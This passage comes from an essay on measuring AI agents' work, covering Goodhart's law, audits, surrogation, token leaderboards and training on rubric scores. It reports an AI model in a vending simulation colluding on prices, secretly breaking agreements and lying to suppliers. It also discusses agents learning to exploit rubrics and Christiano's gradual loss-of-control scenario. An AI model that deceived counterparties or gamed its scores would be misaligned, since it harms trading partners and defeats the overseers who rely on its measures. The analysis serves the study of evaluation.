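Building the tests can take longer than judging the work. Auditors spent just over 1,100 hours on the tasks, answers and rubrics for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026). Thomson Reuters (2026) says CoCoBench, its set of several hundred legal tasks, took more than 15,000 hours to build, including engineering.

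Suppose a buyer costs $60 an hour and needs half an hour to check a supplier memo against the main files. Auditing 100 memos costs $3,000, and auditing 1,090 costs $32,700 in every period. Whether to review a particular memo depends on the chance of a serious fault, the chance that the buyer catches it, and the harm it would do. If 4% of memos have such a fault and buyers catch 80% of them, a $30 review pays for itself only when the fault would cost more than

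$30 / (0.04 × 0.8) ≈ $940.

A wrong termination fee could easily cost that much, but a mistake in a memo about stationery probably wouldn't. Perhaps 30% of flagged memos have a serious fault, so the threshold for them falls to $125.

An audit that only estimates quality is useful if the result could change a decision. If the company would keep the agent at either 75% or 80%, it gains little from the 1,090 audits needed to tell those two levels apart. If it would drop the agent at 60%, 100 audits per period give it a good chance of noticing a fall that large. A company that commissions only 20 supplier memos a year can have a buyer read them all in about ten hours, which is much cheaper than building a scoring system.

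## Checking scores against results in use

Even a careful audit only shows what buyers think of the agent's memos. To find out whether a memo that scores 90 serves the head of purchasing better than one that scores 75, the company has to compare the scores with later results, such as whether she accepts the memo, how long she spends repairing it, or whether the company reverses the decision.

Suppose the company scores 300 memos, hides the scores from the people who receive them, and records what happens next. (A reader who knows that a memo got 90 may accept it more readily, which would make the score look better than it is.) The results might look like this:

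| Score | Memos | Accepted without changes | Average repair time | Decision reversed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | 100 | 70% | 20 minutes | 6% |
| 70 to 84 | 100 | 55% | 45 minutes | 7% |
| Below 70 | 100 | 20% | 2 hours | 8% |

In this invented case, the score is a good guide to how much repair a memo needs but almost useless for predicting whether the decision lasts, because the difference between six and eight reversals could easily be due to chance.

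Most companies would never collect the data in the bottom row, because they would hold back the low-scoring memos. If they release only memos that score 80 or more, they compare memos of fairly similar quality, and the score seems less predictive than it is. One remedy is to ask recipients to judge a few of the held-back memos as if they had received them.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to try this because a project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared maintainers' decisions with scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI audited. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the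 projects had already merged. Nearly all the AI-written changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them were already part of the project. Standards may have changed since then, and maintainers differ in what they accept.

METR used the 68% to adjust the agents' results. A model close to the study's average passed the tests on about 57% of problems, and maintainers accepted its changes on about 22%, a gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 22% by 0.68 gives 32%, which narrows the gap to about 24 points. Evaluators use the same correction for an AI judge with known error rates. Here it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, 32% is too high and the real gap is wider. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from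 only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but had bugs or didn't fix the problem. Some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which was much more common with GPT-5 than with Anthropic's models. Because a maintainer could tidy up verbose code quickly, METR also counted changes that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so minor flaws can't explain most of the gap.

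The tests may also have put the models in the wrong order. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half of the time, measured by the time a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models on the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last on the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. METR considers these estimates less stable than those in the earlier study that introduced the method, because this benchmark's tasks vary less in length.

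The comparison was unequal. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because real projects often require tests. Maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use.

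METR assumed that reviewers would also have rejected any change that failed the tests. It checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit found many tests that were too strict, but it focused on problems that a strong model kept failing. METR didn't choose its 27 problems at random either. If the tests rejected more good work than METR assumed, the gap between test and review pass rates is somewhat smaller than it reported.

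The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result can't show how large the gap is for current agents. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best available on release. The adjusted gap also ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. A company therefore can't estimate its acceptance rate by taking 24 points off a coding score, and would have to ask its own reviewers.

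### Advertisements rated and then shown

A maintainer's decision is still an expert's opinion, whereas *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared ratings with the behaviour of people who did not know they were judging anything. Each of 2,310 participants worked for 40 minutes in October 2024 with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The teams made more than 11,000 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Another 1,195 people rated the advertisements from 1 to 7 on the text, the image, and how likely they would be to click.

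The researchers then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025. They chose these evenly from across the range of click ratings, so they had results for more than just the best work. X showed the advertisements about 4.9 million times, and people clicked on them 7,546 times.

Text ratings predicted clicks, but only slightly. A text rating one point higher went with about 3.5% more clicks, which is about five more per 100,000 showings at the average rate of 153. Image ratings didn't predict how often people clicked. Raters also estimated how likely they were to click, which was the question closest to the result the researchers wanted to predict. These estimates added nothing detectable once the analysis included the text and image ratings. They could still be useful on their own, because raters who liked an advertisement's text probably also said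 they were more likely to click.

Part of the reason is that clicks are a very noisy measure of a single advertisement. Each advertisement got fewer than four clicks on average, and chance alone would typically move that number by about two in either direction. Reliably detecting a 3.5% difference between two advertisements would take roughly 12,800 clicks on each, more than the whole campaign received. Ju and Aral could find the effect only by pooling 2,000 advertisements. X's software also influenced who saw each advertisement. The researchers allowed for differences in spending, but their results still depend on how X placed the advertisements.

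The study also shows how an overall result can hide a difference in quality. Teams with an AI agent wrote text that raters scored about a third of a point higher, but their images scored slightly lower. The better text should have raised clicks by about 1%, but Ju and Aral found no overall difference in clicks between the two kinds of team. A company that looked only at clicks would conclude that the AI partner made no difference. The ratings would give it a reason to try AI for the text and people for the images.

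### Time that recipients lose

Acceptance can also be a poor measure if the recipient accepts bad work and quietly repairs it. In 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University popularised the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to be useful. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% of whom had received workslop in the previous month. They reported spending about two hours on each instance. The researchers valued this time at $186 a month for each affected employee.

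According to Fortune (2025), the survey's researchers calculated the cost of workslop from the time and salaries that respondents reported. Nobody examined the documents, so respondents decided what counted as workslop, and some may have blamed AI for a colleague's ordinary bad work.

The two hours also aren't all due to AI, since recipients had to deal with poor memos before chatbots existed. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, BetterUp's Alex Liebscher says that respondents spent only about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, the extra 20 minutes cost about a sixth of it, or $31 a month.

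*Workslop*, a preprint on a representative survey of 962 US desk workers, found similar levels. Of those surveyed, 38% had received such work and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it on average, and 52.7% admitted to having sent some. Sending it was more common among people who trusted AI highly or whose employers encouraged them to use it. These figures are also self-reported, so they can confirm that the complaint is widespread but not how much time people lose.

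*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Microsoft, asked employees a more open question about what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. About 990 people answered. Nearly two-thirds said that the sender should at least read and check the work before sending it, and 187 (18.9%) complained that unchecked work shifts effort to the recipient. The question didn't mention effort, so these complaints are better evidence that people care about the problem than yes-or-no answers would be. But the study didn't measure how often unchecked work does this.

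Some of the cost falls outside the company that produced the work. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) mention in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that Deloitte Australia had to apologise for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the Australian government. If a client finds and corrects such errors without complaining, the company will record the project as a success.

A company could measure repair time directly by assigning requests at random to the agent or the analyst and logging how long recipients spend on each memo. Suppose the analyst needs six hours to write a memo, or 15 minutes to brief the agent to write it. The head of purchasing spends half an hour reading a memo from the analyst or a good one from the agent, but a bad one from the agent takes her four hours. If a quarter of the agent's memos are bad, she spends an average of about 82 minutes on each, 52 minutes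 more than before. She could truthfully say in a survey that AI has added to her work. But each memo also saves the analyst five and three-quarter hours, so the company still gains unless an hour of her time is worth more than about six and a half hours of the analyst's.

### Why results are an unreliable standard

Judging an agent by the results of its work, instead of by ratings, is difficult because the results come late, often after the company has replaced the agent. For example, if an agent writes a memo recommending a supplier, the company has to wait to see whether that supplier delivers on time and at a good price.

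Luck makes the connection weaker still. Psychologists have a standard formula for how errors in two measurements hide the relationship between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of result).

Suppose the quality of a memo and the quality of the resulting choice have a true correlation of 0.7. The buyers' scores have a reliability of 0.8, but only a fifth of the variation in a supplier's first-year performance reflects how good the choice was, and the rest comes from strikes, floods and the price of rubber. The observed correlation would then be 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.28. The company might conclude that its scores are nearly useless, when the correlation is low mainly because first-year performance is such a noisy measure of the choice. Scoring more memos would make the estimate more precise, but the correlation would stay at about 0.28 unless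 the company found a less noisy result to measure.

Other people affect results too. The head of purchasing may ignore a good memo, or make a good decision despite a bad one because she knows the supplier. The difficulty of the case also matters, since a strong legal brief can still lose a weak case. *JudgmentBench* therefore rejects testing evaluators on whether they can pick the winning side's brief, because they might do so by spotting the stronger case rather than the better brief.

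Differences in difficulty can even make the better worker look worse. Suppose the company gives most of its routine requests to the agent and most of its difficult ones to the analyst, and counts how many of the resulting decisions it later reverses:

| | Routine requests | Difficult requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 8 of 80 reversed (10%) | 8 of 20 reversed (40%) | 16% |
| Analyst | 1 of 20 reversed (5%) | 24 of 80 reversed (30%) | 25% |

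The analyst does better on both kinds of request, but the agent has the lower total. Collecting more memos wouldn't change this pattern. The company would instead have to compare similar requests or assign requests at random, and few managers would let their hardest contracts be assigned to an agent at random.

Results that arrive sooner are easier to collect. The company can see within a day whether the head of purchasing accepted a memo, and within a month whether she had to ask for missing facts. These results are less affected by events such as floods and strikes, but depend more on her judgement. She could accept a memo with a wrong termination fee and not discover the mistake until the bill arrives. A sensible company would follow a few of its largest decisions to the end, and rely on acceptance and repair time for the rest. If it sets targets for any of these results, people will have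 a reason to change how they record them.

### Businesses scored in money

Simulations can remove some of the delay and luck. Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and deals with failed deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's year-end money balance, averaged over five runs. Averaging removes some of the luck, and researchers don't have to wait a real year for the result. They can also give several agents the same business.

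In another version, agents compete for customers and can email each other. Scores from this version aren't comparable with those of agents that run a business alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 signed price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, broke 11 agreements, and lied to suppliers.

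This reduces the score only if it costs the agent money before the year ends. In a real business, fixing prices with competitors could lead to prosecution, and a supplier who discovered the lies might refuse to deliver the following spring. The balance also leaves out unsold stock, so an agent could raise its score by letting the machine run empty in the last weeks. Because an agent's earnings have no fixed maximum, $11,182 doesn't show how close the agent came to running the business well.

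Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real shop either. Futurism describes an experiment in which one AI agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, later beat competing models in the simulation. It may be better at business, or simulated customers may be easier to deal with than journalists. Separating these explanations would require running the same model in both settings.

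A shop owner who wants an agent to deal with suppliers needs to know about the broken agreements as well as the balance. Andon Labs could count them because the simulation kept the agents' emails. An owner who saw only a good year-end bank statement would have no reason to look for them.

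## How a measure comes to replace the goal in an organisation

Suppose the company finds that its scores predict how much repair a supplier memo will need. The head of purchasing would naturally start to use them, perhaps by paying analysts a bonus for high scores or by renewing the contract of whichever AI vendor scores best. But the company gathered its evidence when nobody gained anything by raising the scores. Once people have a reason to raise them, the scores may no longer predict how much repair a memo will need.

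### Two laws from the 1970s

The economist Charles Goodhart met this problem at the Bank of England. In 1970 the Bank published his research showing that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on lending, since it seemed able to control the money supply through interest rates alone. The new policy began in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes this largely to the new policy, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying much better interest. Such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and the one that failed worst was almost always for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen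 as its main indicator.

Goodhart put this observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

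The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the same decade, about social statistics such as crime rates and test scores. He argued that the more people use such a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores a poor measure of what the pupils knew. The pupils had also spent their lessons memorising answers. Campbell's law covers this damage to the lessons as well as the loss of information that Goodhart's law covers.

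### Four ways a score and quality come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may not address another.

The regressional variant needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose the company has 100 memos and picks the one with the highest score, where

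score = quality + error.

Suppose quality and error are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, each with a standard deviation of one unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 units. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5 units, above the average score. Quality accounts for half of the variation in scores, so on average half of that lead, about 1.8 units, comes from quality and the rest from luck.

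The company should still choose the top-scoring memo, because a memo picked at random would on average be no better than a typical one. But it shouldn't expect the memo to be as good as its score. Averaging scores from several buyers helps. If three buyers with independent errors score every memo, the chosen memo is on average 2.2 units better than a typical one, compared with 2.5 units if the scores were perfect.

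This reassuring result depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with long enough tails, pushing the score ever higher becomes useless for the real goal or even harmful to it. As a rough illustration, a judge's software might misread one memo in 100 and add ten units to that memo's score. A batch of 100 would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one misread memo, and if it did, a misread memo would almost certainly get the top score, however ordinary it was.

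In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. Suppose past memos cited between 5 and 15 of the 40 files, quality rose by two points with each extra file, and memos that cited 15 averaged 80 out of 100. If that trend continued, a memo that cited all 40 would score 130 out of 100. But a two-page memo that cites every file has little room left for an argument. Reading a few memos that cite nearly all the files would have prevented this mistake, but adding more judges would not.

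The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure directly. Analysts who read the contracts closely tend to give page references and get the notice dates right. If the company notices this pattern and instructs the agent to include page references, the agent will include them, but the notice dates will improve only if the instruction also makes the agent read more closely.

In the adversarial variant, other people have goals of their own and respond to the measure. Supplier A might learn that the company drops suppliers with many late deliveries, and start asking the plant to agree to a new date the day before each delivery is due. Its record would improve while the production line still stood idle. A reward can have the same effect on people who are supposed to be helping. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how the French colonial government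 in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A model in training can likewise learn to exploit a rubric, although nobody intends it to.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second point is fair, since Goodhart's banks changed their behaviour, while nobody did in the case of the 100 memos. But when a high-scoring agent disappoints, a company still has to find out whether the agent was lucky or somebody gamed the score. A good first step is to score new work from the same agent, because luck will mostly disappear from the new scores, whereas a trick that works on the judge will probably work again.

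### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Even honest staff will neglect some of their work if the company pays only for the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this idea to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output.

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees an imperfect measure of some tasks and nothing of the others, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Suppose an analyst spends some hours extracting prices from the files, which the company can measure, and others working out which supplier suits the plant, which it can't. The best bonus for an hour's worth of measured work is

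bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k).

B₁ is the value to the company of one more hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that one more measured hour displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus further if the worker dislikes risk (r), the measurement is noisy (σ²), or the company has to raise the bonus a lot to get another hour (k).

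Suppose an hour spent on prices is worth $100, an hour of thinking about the plant is worth $80, and each extra hour on prices displaces half an hour of thinking. If the measurement is perfect, the denominator is 1 and the best bonus is $100 − 0.5 × $80, or $60. The company should pay $40 less than the hour on prices is worth, even though it can measure the prices exactly. If the thinking were worth $200 an hour, the best bonus would be zero.

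The result is stronger if the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. The worker then responds to any bonus for prices by spending all their time on prices. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even to a worker who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that people do some work without a bonus and will divide their time as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for most analysts, but a fixed wage would be a poor choice for someone who does as little as possible.

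The model fits some evidence about real firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research which found that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where each person's sales were hard to measure. Their model predicts this because employers can give their own staff weaker incentives. Companies also value help between colleagues but rarely measure it. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) describes a study of Australian workers, mostly in manufacturing, who helped their colleagues less when promotion depended on individual performance.

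### Taking the measure for the goal

The analyst in this model knows that a bonus and a good memo are different things, but people can also lose sight of the difference. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls this surrogation, which happens when managers act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to please customers may come to think that the job is to raise survey scores. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that participants were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

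Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, compared performance pay with fixed pay. Eighty online workers acted as managers and made decisions about a short business case. Akinyele randomly assigned them to one kind of pay and to a company culture that stressed either control or flexibility. They received $2.50 for taking part and could earn up to $9, depending on their group and their decisions. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more, meaning they treated the measure as if it were the strategy itself. Culture made no detectable difference, but with only about 40 people in each culture group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

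Self-interest may also explain some of the effect of pay, since a person can chase a number for the money without confusing it with the goal. *Surrogation*, another experimental study, found that managers surrogated when a measure was present, even when no pay was attached to it. It also supports the explanation that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart.

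The best-known business example is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Harris and Tayler (2019), in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, argue that a measure had replaced the bank's strategy of building long-term relationships with customers. The bank tracked its progress on that strategy by counting how many products each customer had, and its chief executive's slogan was "Eight is great".

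Surrogation probably explains the managers better than the staff. An employee who opens an account in a customer's name without asking can hardly believe that this builds a relationship. Employees under investigation most often blamed pressure to meet quotas. Harris and Tayler reply that without the count there could have been no quotas or pressure. That is true, but banks where nobody forges accounts also count them. The distinction matters to the head of purchasing because reminding analysts what the memo is for could help if they have confused the score with the goal, but not if they know the difference and need the bonus.

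### Leaderboards for using AI

In 2026 all of this happened quickly at several technology companies. They wanted employees to use AI more, and the easiest thing to count was tokens (word fragments). People soon called the resulting competition "tokenmaxxing".

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the leaderboard recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

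Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard, according to a Financial Times report that Roytburg (2026) describes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told staff that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews. Several employees thought managers were watching it anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. A number can change behaviour without any formal reward if people suspect it matters.

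Counting usage is defensible at the start. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson who disliked Amazon's leaderboard, told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. Conaway (2026) makes a similar point in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research programme on software teams. Using AI doesn't guarantee better results, but a team that never uses it can't benefit. About 30% of the developers in DORA's survey had little or no trust in AI's output. A count can also identify heavy users who may have methods worth teaching, although Conaway has heard of developers hiding their best methods to stay ahead of colleagues.

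Token usage is most informative at the bottom of the range. A developer who uses no tokens in a month isn't using the tool, and a manager can ask why. A manager can learn much less from the difference between 100 million and a billion tokens, because it could come from a large project, a wasteful method or an agent left running overnight.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended high token use by saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Even if the figure is right, it comes from one person, who was presumably very good already. Excellent engineers may use many tokens because they have many good ideas to try. A weaker engineer who spends as much won't necessarily produce as much, just as page references don't make an agent read contracts. Jensen Huang said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer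 on $500,000 used less than $250,000 of tokens, but he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that process them.

Meta's leaderboard went offline two days after the press reported on it. The notice on the page attributed this to its data being shared outside the company, not to wasteful use, and Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily. The company reportedly kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Meta and Amazon had both dropped their internal tracking by July, after employees gave AI useless tasks. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly told staff: "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI." Uber used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month.

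Shopify took the milder course of renaming its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to make it less of a contest, and added automatic checks that catch runaway agents and unusual spending. Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, would rank engineers by what they produce instead. That is closer to the goal, but somebody still has to define output, and Conaway notes that software managers already had this problem with lines of code.

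### Paying for each resolved conversation

Some companies now pay for customer-service agents by results. When Intercom introduced its agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolved. This has an advantage over charging by the message, which would reward a vendor for long, useless conversations.

A conversation can be counted as resolved even when the customer's problem hasn't been solved. Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the last answer without asking for more help. Its competitor Zendesk has used a stricter definition, with a waiting period and a check by an AI model. But a customer who stops replying may have solved the problem, given up, decided to telephone, or believed a wrong answer. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after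 his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and he booked his tickets. A rule that counts a conversation as resolved when the customer doesn't ask for more help would have counted this one, but a Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to compensate him.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company and 600 leave without asking for a human, which counts as a resolution. The agent solved the problem for 450, another 90 gave up, and 60 left with a wrong answer. At 99 cents per resolution, the company pays $594, or $1.32 for each problem solved. If the vendor then makes it harder to reach a human and 50 more people give up, the resolution rate rises from 60% to 65% and the bill goes up by $49.50, although the agent has solved no more problems.

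There is little public evidence of how often this happens, because a published resolution rate counts every case that meets the publisher's own definition of resolved. Repeat contacts are more informative, since many customers with an unsolved problem will come back. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Both accounts come from the company, and neither shows how many of the customers who didn't come back were satisfied. A buyer could find out by contacting a random sample of them a week later, and could write the result into the contract.

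### A stronger pull towards what is measurable

These examples involve single companies, most of which could change course. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that capable AI could cause the same problem across a whole society.

Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A system can pursue an easily measured goal, such as persuading a customer to buy, by trial and error, keeping whatever raises the number. Helping the customer work out what is true is much harder to measure, so progress depends more on people understanding what they want and reasoning about how to get it. Christiano argues that machine learning greatly strengthens trial and error. If it does less for human reasoning about hard-to-measure goals, power will shift towards reducing reported crime rather than making people safer, and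 towards raising reported satisfaction rather than helping people live well.

People would notice some of the damage and add new measures to correct it. Christiano expected this to work for a while. But each correction gives the systems another measure to raise, and as they improve, they may find ways to satisfy all the measures without people being able to tell that something is wrong. Society could gradually lose control of its direction without a single dramatic failure. Manheim and Garrabrant raise a related concern that the harm from a flawed measure grows with the power people put into raising it, and AI adds a great deal of power.

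Institutions can correct themselves, as companies did when they scrapped their token leaderboards within months. But excessive token use produces a large bill, which finance departments notice at once. Christiano's worry is mostly about harms that are harder to notice, such as a customer believing a wrong answer, which doesn't show up in the accounts, at least at first.

AI could also make other goals easier to measure. No company could afford to have experts read every customer conversation, but an automated judge can check them all for wrong answers. This could weaken the argument considerably, provided the judge doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the agent. But the judge used on the Remote Labor Index overrated newer agents, which is a reason to doubt that better measurement will follow automatically.

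A third objection is that current models learn a great deal from human writing and can follow an instruction such as "tell the customer if you aren't sure", even though nobody has turned its aim into a number. Christiano's argument applies most directly to systems that developers train on measured results, and it weakens to the extent that models pursue what people mean. Developers do, however, train heavily on measured results. No existing experiment can settle the argument, because it is a forecast about many institutions over many years. The examples so far are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how far it will go.

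### What companies can do about it

The most common advice is to use several measures, so that a trick that raises one will show up in another. Conaway suggests pairing the speed of software delivery with the cost of each accepted change and the share of code that developers have to rewrite. For supplier memos, the company could pair the score with repair time. The experiments by Choi and colleagues support this advice, but they tested whether people confuse a measure with a goal, not whether a company gets better results. Wells Fargo moved to at least a dozen measures after the scandal, but it also scrapped sales goals and stopped paying for cross-selling, so its experience can't show which change mattered. Extra measures can also share a weakness, such as a bias towards polish.

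Audits are more direct. Suppose the average memo score rises from 74 to 84 after the company introduces a bonus, but buyers who check a random sample against the contracts find that quality has risen only from 71 to 72. Then nearly all of the gain is in the score and not in the quality of the memos. The auditors need a different method from the one that produces the score, or they may repeat its mistakes. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that contractors were teaching the test. That is one case, and audits that found nothing rarely become famous, but it is hard to see how anyone could have discovered the problem from the test scores alone.

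A company can also separate the measures it uses to learn from those it uses to reward. Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted census figures more than election counts, even though elections had far more safeguards against fraud. He thought this was because votes decided who got jobs and power, while hardly anyone used the census for political decisions. By the same reasoning, the company could keep a set of audited memos that never affects an analyst's bonus, a vendor's contract or an agent's training. This works only if people believe the company's promise not to use the memos for these purposes. Amazon made a similar promise about token counts, but some employees still acted as if their managers were judging them by the counts.

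Most lower back pain goes away within a few weeks, so the American hospital group Intermountain Healthcare began to track whether doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending a scan or a more invasive treatment. It paid no bonus for waiting, and set the target at 80% because some patients need treatment at once. Practising doctors had helped to design the strategy. Harris and Tayler report that this approach kept doctors focused on good care, but their evidence is what people at Intermountain told them, and Tayler had advised the organisation. An experiment gives some independent support for involving the people who do the work. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who helped to select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. According to Harris and Tayler, merely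 talking to people about the strategy isn't enough.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests dividing the job. One person could extract prices and dates, with a bonus for accuracy, while another compares the suppliers and recommends one, on a fixed salary. The bonus would then give nobody a reason to neglect the comparison. But the second person would no longer read the contracts, where they might have noticed something that nobody thought to extract.

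Defenders of measurement think critics blame the number for its users' mistakes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* (2019), a reply to Harris and Tayler, compares this to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The comparison is a little unfair, because drivers aren't paid for high speedometer readings. But doing without measures also causes problems. The insurance underwriters in Kahneman's audit relied on professional judgement, and nobody knew how much they disagreed until somebody measured it. A head of purchasing who threw out the scores and relied on her impression of each memo might well favour confident, polished memos, or those by analysts she likes, and she would have no record that could reveal the habit. She therefore has good reason to keep scoring the memos, though not to base anyone's pay on the scores.

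## What happens when agents are trained on the score

A developer may also want to train the agent on the memo scores, which makes whatever raises the score more common in the agent's work. The score then acts as an incentive, as pay does for an analyst, but the agent has no fixed wage or professional pride to offset it.

### From a rubric score to a reward

The usual training method is a form of reinforcement learning. A model answers the same request several times, and an automated judge uses the rubric to give each answer a score, called the reward. Training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

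A widely used version called GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes four supplier memos, and a judge scores them with the earlier five-criterion rubric, giving credit for penalties avoided. The memos get 15, 14, 10 and 7 out of 19, an average of 11.5. Their advantages are 1.09, 0.78, −0.47 and −1.41, so training moves the model towards the first two memos and away from the others. If the memo that scored 14 contains the invented reject rate, training on this group makes the model slightly more likely to invent such figures.

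One mistake by the judge can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the memo with 10 points says only that the contracts "need attention", and the judge wrongly gives it the 4 points for spotting Supplier A's renewal clause. Its score rises to 14, above the new average of 12.5, so training makes the model more likely to write memos like it. If the judge regularly accepts a vague sentence about contracts, the model will learn to write one.

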